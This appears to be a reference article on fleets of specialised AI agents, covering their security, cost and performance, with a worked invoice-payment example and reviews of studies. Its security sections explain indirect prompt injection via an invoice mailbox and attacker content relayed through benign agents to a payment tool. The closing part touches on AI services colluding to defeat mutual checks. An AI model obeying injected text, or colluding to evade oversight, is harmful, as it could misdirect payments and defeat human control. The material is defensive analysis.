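# Fleets of specialised AI agents and their security

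## What a fleet of specialised agents is

A fleet of specialised AI agents is a set of agents, run by one organisation, that divide a job among themselves and pass work, data or authority to one another. An agent is a language model that chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, reads the result and then chooses the next action. The main alternative is a single general agent that does the whole job and has every tool the job needs. The choice between the two designs affects cost and quality, and it also affects security because it determines which agent reads material from strangers and which can move money, change records or send mail.

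### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in ordinary software that supplies a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads these and writes a request, for example to search a mailbox for today's messages. The software runs the search and adds the result to the record. The model then reads the updated record and writes its next request. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the software reaches a limit on steps.

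This feedback makes an agent's security problems different from a chatbot's. In a plain chatbot, a malicious input usually results only in a bad answer. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same input can change an agent's next action, which can change a file or a database, and the agent may later read the changed file and rely on it.

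A general agent has one loop and one record. A fleet has several of each, and each agent sees its own record plus whatever the others send it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The number of models doesn't matter. Five agents can share one model and still be a fleet, while a program that plans, criticises and checks a draft inside a single participant is one agent.

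### One invoice, handled two ways

Suppose a company receives invoices by email and pays them by bank transfer. It builds a fleet of five agents for the job.

| Agent | Job | Tools | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Divides the task, assigns the parts, combines the results | Requests to the other four agents | No direct access to mail, records or money |
| Mail reader | Extracts the details of each invoice | Mailbox search, attachment reader | Read the invoice mailbox |
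| Supplier-lookup agent | Finds the supplier's record | Supplier database | Read supplier records |
| Ledger agent | Matches the invoice to an order and records the debt | Accounting system | Read orders, write entries for money owed |
| Payment agent | Sends the transfer | Banking service | Pay suppliers on file, up to a set limit |

A packaging supplier emails an invoice for £4,200. The orchestrator gives the mail reader the message's identifier, and the mail reader opens the attachment and returns the supplier's name, invoice number, order number, amount and bank account. The orchestrator sends the name to the supplier-lookup agent. That agent may need two or three turns of its own loop, because the invoice gives the supplier's trading name and the database lists its registered name. It returns the supplier's number and the account on file, and the orchestrator checks that the two accounts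 match. The ledger agent then finds the purchase order, confirms that the amount agrees and records £4,200 as owed. Finally, the orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay that entry, and the payment agent transfers the money.

The orchestrator in this design cannot access the bank directly, but its requests start payments, so its influence extends well beyond its own tools.

A general agent would do the same job in one loop, with the mailbox, supplier database, accounting system and banking service all among its tools. It has no handovers in which information could get lost. If the supplier writes that half the boxes will arrive next month, the general agent still has that sentence in its record when it matches the order. In the fleet, the ledger agent learns of it only if the mail reader included it in its report and the orchestrator passed it on. The drawback of the simpler design is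 that the agent that can send money also has the supplier's full email in its record. Baek and colleagues say of single agents in general that keeping everything in one place preserves context but also concentrates authority.

### Four senses of "narrow"

People describe the agents in a fleet as narrow or specialised, and they can mean any of four things.

An agent can have a narrow *model*, which is a small one or one that its developer has fine-tuned (trained further on examples of a particular task). Developers use narrow models mostly because they cost less. An agent can also have a narrow *role*, which its instructions or a fixed sequence of steps define. It can have few *tools*, or few *permissions*, which limit what its tools may do. For example, the same database tool might allow one agent to read supplier records and another to rewrite them.

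An agent's model, tools, permissions and instructions can each be broad or narrow independently of the others. The payment agent might run on the most capable general model available and have only one tool, but with dangerously broad permission to pay any account in the world. A small model fine-tuned to read invoices could run with an administrator's password for the whole mail system. An agent instructed only to read email might also have a tool for sending it, because the developer connected the complete email service without removing the tools the agent didn't need.

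The four also differ in how firmly they hold. A role written into instructions works only as long as the model follows the instructions. A missing tool or a refused permission is a limit in the surrounding software, and it stays in force whatever the model writes. (A fixed workflow falls on the firmer side too, if ordinary code decides which step comes next.)

In practice, specialised agents usually run on general-purpose models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use, carried out between April and November 2025. Seventeen of the 20 teams used proprietary models, mostly the strongest on offer, and 14 did no fine-tuning. Teams said that fine-tuning took a lot of work and that they had to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. They kept their agents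 narrow in other ways. Sixteen of the 20 laid out the sequence of work in advance, and 68% of the surveyed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One team's agent for diagnosing faults could read production systems and write bug reports but could not change anything. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it.

Pan and colleagues also asked how many models each system used, and 59% of the 22 respondents reported more than one. The figure is rough because the sample is so small, and a system with several models does not necessarily have several specialised agents. Some teams sent easy subtasks to cheaper models or added a speech model. Others kept an old model running beside a new one because the upgrade had broken their workflows.

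Commercial products also use one general model in many roles. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps dated notes on AI tools, recorded that subagents became generally available in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in March 2026. Users can write custom agents, each with its own instructions and, optionally, its own model. Codex also includes ready-made types named "explorer", "worker" and "default", though Willison could not tell from the documentation how the last two differed. According to its developer, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, can create and direct up to 100 sub-agents for a task without predefined roles.

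Designers who do define roles divide the work in several ways. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 conference talks by practitioners from September 2024 to September 2025. Some speakers split a task into stages, and some copied their company's departments, with one agent for sales and another for personnel. Others started with the tools, giving an agent a specific set for analysis or repair instead of trying to make it more intelligent. Companies chose what to present in public, so the talks are better evidence of which designs exist than of how common each one is.

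### Stars, chains and meshes

A fleet's topology is the pattern of which agents can communicate with each other. In a *star*, every agent communicates only with the orchestrator at the centre, as in the invoice fleet above. In a *chain*, each agent passes its results to the next, for example from the mail reader to the supplier-lookup agent, then to the ledger agent and finally to the payment agent. In a full *mesh*, any agent can send a message to any other. Five agents need four links in a star or a chain and ten in a mesh, and a mesh of 20 agents needs 190.

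Each pattern creates different risks. The centre of a star is a convenient place to enforce rules, but Baek and colleagues note that whoever gains control of it can influence every agent around it. A chain allows a check at each handover, but a mistake near the start passes to later agents, and the payment agent has no other channel through which to learn of it. Agents in a mesh can check one another's work, but they also have to judge messages from many senders. For example, the payment agent might receive a request directly from the mail reader.

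Real fleets mix these shapes. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, ran hundreds of agents at once for nearly a week to build a web browser. According to Willison's summary of the company's account, planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. This arrangement is roughly a tree, or a star whose points are themselves stars. In other systems the links between agents change during the work, which makes it harder to reconstruct afterwards who asked whom for what.

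Topology also doesn't show which agents hold authority. Yang and colleagues treat the two as separate properties of a system. The invoice fleet, for example, would still be drawn as the same star if the orchestrator held the bank password itself.

### What MCP and A2A carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), one of two protocols that come up constantly in this field, connects an agent to tools and data. A service such as the accounting system publishes a list of the functions it offers, with a name, a written description and the expected inputs for each. The agent's model reads the list and requests a function, and the service sends back a result. The descriptions and results both become part of the text the model reads and can take up much of it, which is one practical reason to give an agent few tools. Willison quotes the programmer Peter Steinberger, who found in October 2025 that connecting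 the MCP service of GitHub, a site for storing code, used 23,000 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models read) before any work had begun.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, and it sends back messages, progress reports and finished work. In the invoice example, the ledger agent could use MCP to reach the accounting system, and the orchestrator could use A2A to reach a payment agent that the bank supplies. A fleet can also work without either protocol, for example when one program starts all the agents and passes text between them.

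A standard format does not guarantee that the right information travels with a request. Yang and colleagues warn that a fleet's run can become unsafe even when each exchange is valid on its own, because a summary or delegation can drop the record of where a request came from or who authorised it.

### Prompt injection, trust boundaries and least privilege

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one body of text and cannot always tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker enters the text into the agent's own input, and indirect if the agent reads the text while working, for example in a web page, a document or a tool's output. The invoice company is exposed to indirect injection because anyone who knows the address of its invoice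 mailbox can send mail to it.

That mailbox is a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The general agent has such boundaries with its users, its tools and the outside world. The fleet has all of these, plus the links between its agents. When the mail reader reports a bank account number to the orchestrator, the number is still a stranger's data, and receiving it through another agent does not make it more reliable.

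Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the access its job requires. The mail reader therefore has no banking tool, and an attacker who takes control of it through a malicious invoice cannot order a payment directly. An attacker who used the same invoice to take control of the general agent could, because that agent can make payments. This restriction on access is most of the security case for fleets, but it is incomplete because the mail reader still sends its report to agents with more power. Yang and colleagues cite work in which an attacker's content passed through benign specialists to a privileged tool.

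### How far the shift has gone

Products for running fleets are now common. Anthropic and OpenAI both released tools for managing teams of agents on 5 February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots* (2026), and by March Willison had listed subagent features in several coding tools. The number of organisations that rely on fleets is harder to establish, because most surveys count agents of any kind.

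KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) covered 204 executives and business leaders at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. In April and May 2026, 18% said their organisation was orchestrating multiple agents across workflows, up from 9% a quarter earlier, and another 6% were still developing multi-agent systems. The share deploying any agents barely changed, from 55% to 53%, so the growth seems to have come from companies connecting agents they already had. These are self-reports from very large firms, and 18% of the sample is about 37 people. KPMG's global survey for the first quarter, as reported by TechInformed, also put orchestration across workflows at 9%, with 17% developing or implementing multi-agent systems.

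Surveys of agents in general give higher numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% the year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (Anthropic, 2025), a vendor's survey of over 500 technical leaders, found that 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work. Neither result measures fleets, because one general agent can do multi-stage work.

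Usage data would be better evidence than executives' answers, but little of it is public. Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI* reported that multi-agent use among customers of Databricks, a data-platform company, rose by 327% over four months of 2025. Without the starting level, we can't tell whether the increase was large or very small in absolute terms.

Forecasts and plans go well beyond this. Su and colleagues cite a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. That prediction covers any application containing such an agent, even if the agents never exchange messages. KPMG (2026) reported in May that half of US companies were planning to develop or orchestrate multi-agent systems for their finance departments, where an invoice fleet would be used.

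## Cost and performance compared with a single general agent

A finance department that replaces one general agent with five specialised ones might save money by running each narrow job on a cheaper model, and the five agents together might do the whole job better or faster than one could. Research on the savings deals with narrow models, while research on quality and speed deals mostly with agents that have narrow roles but all run on general models.

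### The argument for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argues that small models are capable enough for most of the calls agents make, suit those calls better than large models do, and cost less. It defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

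Belcak and colleagues think a small model fine-tuned for an agent's job would suffice, because the agent uses little of a general model's ability. The mail reader in the invoice fleet, for example, extracts the same few fields from thousands of attachments, and developers write long instructions to keep a general model to a job like that. The software around the agent needs each answer in one exact format, and a model trained on only that format is less likely to produce another. Developers can also use each call the agent makes as an example to train the small model.

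They cite benchmarks as evidence that small models are capable. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on commonsense reasoning and code generation while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. They estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They would still keep large models for open conversation and general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a later survey, takes the same position and would also keep large models for safety-critical judgement.

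Belcak and colleagues also outline how to convert an existing agent:

1. Record the agent's calls to models and tools, apart from its conversation with the user, in encrypted logs with restricted access.
2. Gather 10,000 to 100,000 examples and strip out personal and confidential data.
3. Sort the calls into clusters automatically, to find jobs that recur, such as extracting fields from a document.
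4. Pick one or more candidate small models for each job, looking at ability, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each candidate on the examples for its job, sometimes by training it to imitate the large model's answers.
6. Retrain the small models, and the router that chooses a model for each call, as usage changes.

The outline does not include comparing the finished small model with the large one on real tasks before switching over. This is a serious omission because the estimates of how much work small models could take over are also untested. Belcak and colleagues examined how three open-source agents use their models and judged that small models could handle 60% of the calls in MetaGPT (which imitates a software company), 40% in Open Operator (workflow automation) and 70% in Cradle (which operates programs through the screen). They did not replace the models and measure the results.

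NVIDIA has a commercial interest here. The paper recommends NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Hymba models and its Dynamo and ChatRTX software, and fine-tuning and local use both need chips of the kind it sells. Large models in data centres need them too, so NVIDIA could benefit from either approach. Still, the paper's benchmarks are the kind an advocate would choose.

### Objections and replies

Belcak and colleagues most often meet the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. They reply that the studies behind this belief hold the model's design constant and ignore fine-tuning, and that a small model can narrow the gap by reasoning for longer. They add that subtasks inside an agent are simple because the agent has already broken the problem down. This last reply assumes that the problem has been broken down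 well, and many systems use a large model to do that.

Belcak and colleagues concede more on economies of scale. A provider that serves one large model to everybody can keep its machines busy, while a company's own invoice-reading model may sit idle overnight and still need staff to maintain it. They call this a valid view and leave the question open, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models. They also accept that large models have a head start in tools and investment that could be decisive.

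NVIDIA promised to publish the correspondence it received. Its page for this has one exchange, from July 2025, and a notice about a backlog. Alexei Novikov pointed out that some practitioners now see reasoning models as an alternative to agent workflows, and that small models would help banks that cannot send customer data to outside services. Belcak said these were good points and replied that small models can reason too.

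*When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism from outside, arguing that models shouldn't be compared by the call at all because an agent's user pays for completed tasks. Suppose a weaker model gets each step right 95% of the time, a stronger one 99%, and a task needs 20 correct steps. The weaker model completes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its attempts, and the stronger model completes 82%. If failed tasks are repeated until they succeed, the weaker model needs about 2.8 attempts per success and the stronger model about 1.2. If the weaker model uses a tenth of the energy per call, it therefore has only about a fourfold advantage per completed task. Each additional step divides that advantage by 0.99/0.95, so it disappears when a task has about 56 steps in total.

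Siraj and Barbati tested the idea on 15 open-weight models and two synthetic agent tasks, measuring the energy the processors used. On 20-step tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model used a tenth as much energy per success as a 27-billion-parameter model. On 100-step tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used nearly four times as much energy per success as an 8-billion-parameter model. Their formula put the crossover point between smaller and larger models within the observed range in 72 of 88 cases. The simple version of the calculation assumes that somebody notices each failure and can try again, which is not true of a payment to the wrong account.

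Two smaller results show that the effect of using a small model depends heavily on its role. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports a 40-task test in which replacing the agent's small model with a large one raised success by 26.7 percentage points and added about $0.027 per task, an increase most businesses would pay. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), by contrast, describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained only to criticise the work of a larger coding agent. With the critic's guidance, an 80-billion-parameter agent solved 25.2% of its software tasks instead of 20.0%, and the total cost fell from $0.08 to $0.03 per task because the agent took fewer steps.

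### The cost claim at late-2026 prices

Prices now vary by much more than NVIDIA's factor of 30. The table gives OpenAI's list prices from late September 2026, the price on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page from November, and the price Willison recorded in August for a Chinese open-weight model.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 |
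| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model costs a hundredth as much as its most expensive. Model size doesn't explain this range, since DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about as much as Luna despite having 304 billion parameters, far too many for a consumer device. Belcak and colleagues were right that agents could do much of their routine work for a small fraction of the top price, but they tied the saving too closely to small models.

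A cheaper model can cost more overall once the cost of correcting its mistakes is included. If reading one invoice takes 5,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, 10,000 invoices a month cost $650 with Astra and $6.50 with Luna. But if Luna misreads one more invoice in every hundred than Astra does, and a clerk paid $30 an hour needs 15 minutes to correct each mistake, the extra corrections cost $750 a month, which is more than Luna saves.

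List prices also don't account for how many tokens a model uses. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that Meta's low-priced Muse Spark 1.1 used more tokens on its tests than Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, which both scored higher. By September, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at between $0.55 and $1.23 for four models with the same overall score. That roughly twofold difference is a useful saving, but much smaller than a hundredfold one.

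Fine-tuning has become less convenient since 2025. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users. A company that wants to follow NVIDIA's procedure can train an open-weight model instead, but it must then run the model or pay someone else to run it. Belcak and colleagues left those costs unsettled. Few of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did any fine-tuning, so most companies will probably use a cheap general model for the easy calls instead of fine-tuning one.

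### Single agents against teams in 260 configurations

Cheaper calls are no help if dividing the work makes the result worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest controlled comparison on this question. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

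- *Independent*: three agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- *Centralised*: an orchestrator directs three agents over as many as five rounds, as in a star.
- *Decentralised*: three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer, as in a mesh.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other some messages.

All five designs had the same instructions, tools and reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. Without an equal budget, a team could outperform a single agent simply by using more tokens. Because the agents in a team shared the budget, each had fewer tokens for reasoning than the single agent did.

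| Benchmark | Work | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
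| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks, and −70.0% means a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. The overall average change was −0.3%.

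Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why the finance and Minecraft results differed so much. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall, in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages about the task. In the finance tasks, separate agents could read regulatory news, read company filings and look at operations without waiting for each other. A single agent with the same budget went through these sources one after another and covered each only thinly.

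Coordination took many more turns even where it helped. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues also report that centralised teams had about a third as many successes per token as single agents, so the matched budget apparently did not cover all the messages.

### How firm the 45% threshold is

This study found that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If that holds, teams of agents will be worth their cost on fewer jobs as models improve.

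The figure comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. The effect of adding agents in this equation is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × *P*, where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the equation predicts that adding agents lowers performance.

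The individual results fit the pattern. On the software benchmark, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of tasks alone and 35% in a centralised team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%. Kim and colleagues say the threshold correctly separated gains from losses in 94% of 16 comparisons on the two benchmarks they added last. Each of those scores comes from only 20 tasks, so a single task changes it by five percentage points. An agent that scored low through bad luck would also tend to score higher on the next test, with or without a team.

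The statistics are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust result because one term passes their strictest checks, but that term shows only that teams score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. The falling returns depend on another term, the 0.236 above. When they allow for having just six benchmarks, its *p*-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. The 0.040 could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. Falling returns are a reasonable expectation, but the 45% figure is too uncertain to use as a cut-off.

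### What the R² and the 87% mean

Kim and colleagues report a cross-validated R² of 0.373 for their equation. R² is the share of the variation in scores that an equation accounts for, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The equation therefore leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained. To cross-validate it, the researchers fitted the equation to four fifths of the results, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. A simpler version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the other 16 terms, most of which describe how the agents coordinate, add 0.013.

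The equation picked the best of the five designs in 87% of held-out cases. Random choice would be right in 20% of cases, and a rule that used only the model's ability was right in 54%. This is a good result, but the held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit the equation. For example, before it was used to predict how teams would do on the finance tasks with a new model, the equation was fitted to results from other models on those same tasks.

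The equation did badly on newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on the web-search benchmark, and each time the equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did better in all three cases. So the ranking of designs seems fairly stable within a familiar kind of work, but a company with new models or an unfamiliar task will have to test both designs itself.

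### Errors that spread

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work came from coordination failures, rather than counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Centralised teams failed on 53.7%.

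The order of the designs still makes sense, because agents in an independent team don't check each other's answers, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the result. An orchestrator that compares the answers first can catch some of these mistakes. For example, single agents left out something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, while centralised teams did so in 8.3%. However, error amplification had no clear effect of its own on success once the equation accounted for the other measures of coordination.

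Kim and colleagues also tested mixed teams, which bear directly on NVIDIA's proposal. Centralised teams that combined stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. With GPT-5 as orchestrator and GPT-5 nano as the workers, success on the web-search benchmark was 19%, against 34% for GPT-5 throughout. Decentralised mixtures did about as well as the strong model alone. The weak models had not been fine-tuned for their tasks, so these results do not refute Belcak and colleagues, but they do show that a team can perform worse when a company puts cheap models under an expensive lead without fine-tuning them.

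*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on web-development tasks. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose again. Total token use rose throughout, so a team of eight cost more than a team of four despite using fewer tokens per agent. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, but this doesn't show that a given job needs that many.

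### Cognition's advice, before and after

Benchmarks seldom show what goes wrong in long, messy work. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has published two accounts of such problems from practice. In the first, *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) advised developers to avoid teams of agents by default. His example was a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, in which an orchestrator asks one agent to build the background and another to build the bird. The first agent misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario, and the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, so the last agent has to combine two parts that don't fit.

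Sending both agents the full original request helps only a little. By the time an orchestrator divides a real job, it has talked with the user, read files and made choices, and any of these may affect what a subtask means. This is context loss: the agent that needs a fact doesn't have it, because another agent left it out of a message. Yan therefore wanted agents to share their complete records. (An agent that sees only a fragment of a job may also fail to recognise a harmful request.)

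Even complete records don't prevent two agents from making incompatible choices at the same time. Every edit involves small, unstated decisions, such as which drawing style to use or how to handle a rare case. In the invoice fleet, the ledger agent might record the full £4,200 as owed while the payment agent sees that half the boxes were late and pays half. Yan proposed using a single agent that works in sequence, with a second model to summarise its history when it grows too long.

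Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some teams of agents now worked in Cognition's products. They worked because only one agent changes the code, while the others search, advise and review without making conflicting changes. Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large project among child agents, but this took far more effort. The managers gave overly detailed orders about code they hadn't studied and assumed that the child agents had the same information they did. The child agents didn't pass on discoveries that the others needed.

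The reviewer is the clearest success, though it goes against part of the earlier advice. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan's first reason is that a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and may question something the user was wrong to ask for. The second is that the reviewer starts with a short record, and models make worse decisions as their records get longer. Devin then uses its fuller knowledge of the job to decide which complaints to act on. Cognition sells both agents and doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, so its figures are evidence that the reviewer finds real faults, but not of how efficiently it does so.

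Cognition had less success with an arrangement it calls the "smart friend", in which a fast, cheap model, SWE-1.5, did the work and could consult a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it was stuck. SWE-1.5 often failed to detect that it was stuck. A weaker model lacks some of the ability needed to spot what it has missed, and so to recognise that a problem is harder than it looks. The usual arrangement, in which a strong model hands easy work to weaker ones, avoids this difficulty because the stronger model decides what to delegate.

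Yan describes several partial fixes. Developers can make the weak model consult the strong one at least once, or whenever it reaches a known trouble spot such as conflicting edits. The weak model does better if it hands over its whole record and asks a broad question, since it is also bad at choosing what to ask. The strong model has to learn to tell the weak one to read an important file it hasn't opened, instead of guessing at the contents. SWE-1.6, the successor, came closer but still fell short of what Cognition wanted. Consultation worked well between two leading models, where the choice depended only on which was better at a task such as debugging or writing tests. For NVIDIA's plan to use small models by default and large ones when needed, this means that the small model should not decide when a large one is needed.

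### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published the day after Cognition's first post, describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts several subagents to look in different places at once, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own test. One task was to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The multi-agent system split the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

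The two companies agree more than their titles suggest. Anthropic's subagents read and report but do not edit a shared product, and Anthropic says that most coding has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does. Anthropic also ran into context loss. When the lead agent gave a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then made the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, suitable tools and clear limits. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic tied the amount of effort to the kind of question: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

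Anthropic found that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. The extra tokens may account for much of the team's gain. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic takes this as support for its design, because separate agents can use more tokens than would fit in one record. But it also means that the 90.2% gain doesn't show that a team is better than a single agent using the same number of tokens. Kim and colleagues equalised reasoning budgets, and their best team gained 9.2% on a related web-search benchmark. The models and tests differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but extra token use is a likely reason for part of the gap.

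Anthropic also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running subagents and searches in parallel. A company that needs answers quickly may consider that worth the extra tokens.

### Which tasks favour division

Splitting work among several agents is most worthwhile for questions that require wide reading. The parts of the question should be independent, the material should be too much for one agent's context, and the answer should be valuable enough to justify the cost of several times as many tokens. Financial research and large searches meet these conditions. A review by an agent that had no part in the work also looks worthwhile, though Cognition's evidence comes from code, where a reported fault is fairly easy to confirm. Short, frequent jobs whose output ordinary software can check, such as extracting the total from an invoice, are good candidates for a cheap model.

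A single agent is usually the better choice when each step depends on the one before, when several agents would have to change the same thing, or when one agent already does the job well. Sources disagree about whether teams of agents handle large sets of tools well. Anthropic says they do, listing work with many complex tools among their strengths, while Kim and colleagues find that teams lose efficiency as the number of tools grows. That result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for having only six benchmarks. The study also did not vary which agent held which tools, so it did not test a fleet in which each agent has only the few tools it needs.

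By these standards, the invoice fleet has a weak case on performance. Matching a supplier, finding the order and making the payment have to happen in sequence and together take a handful of steps. The company could process its thousands of invoices in parallel by running many copies of one general agent. Adding a cheap model for reading attachments and a separate reviewer for large payments would capture most of the gain. Security would have to be the reason for using five agents with separate tools and permissions.

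## Whether many narrow agents are safer than one general system

The security case for the invoice fleet depends on what each agent cannot do. Years before companies ran such fleets, AI safety researchers debated the same idea on a larger scale. They asked whether people could get the benefits of very capable AI from many limited systems, without building one system that could do everything.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

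In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that many narrow agents could be safer than one general system. He described a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Most writing on AI risk at the time assumed a single agent that improves itself, becomes able to do almost anything and pursues its own goal in the world.

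Drexler argues that AI will take over more and more of its own development, because that work consists of human tasks and AI is gradually taking those over. The technology can then improve very quickly without any one system rewriting itself. When people need an ability that no existing service has, the services that develop AI build a new one. He calls the result comprehensive AI services, a collection that is general even though no single service has to be.

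"Narrow" here means a narrow role and limited resources, but a narrow service may still know a great deal. Drexler's example is a translator, which takes in text and returns text. It would translate better if it understood history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

He gives several reasons why such a collection would be easier to manage than one unified agent. A finished service does not alter itself, so developers can test it thoroughly before release. Even if nobody understands its inner workings, they can control it from outside by limiting what information it receives, what it remembers and how much computing power it uses. Services can also check each other, with some proposing plans and others criticising them.

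The usual reply to that last point was that very intelligent systems would collude. Drexler thought collusion would be fragile among many systems with different histories and opposed aims, especially if they made one-off decisions that the others couldn't observe.

Drexler warned that services could help malicious people, make dangerous unified agents easier to build, and interact in ways that produced unplanned agent-like behaviour. He left the conditions for avoiding this last problem to further study.

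### Competition and the overseer

After several conversations with Drexler, Ngo (2019) objected in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

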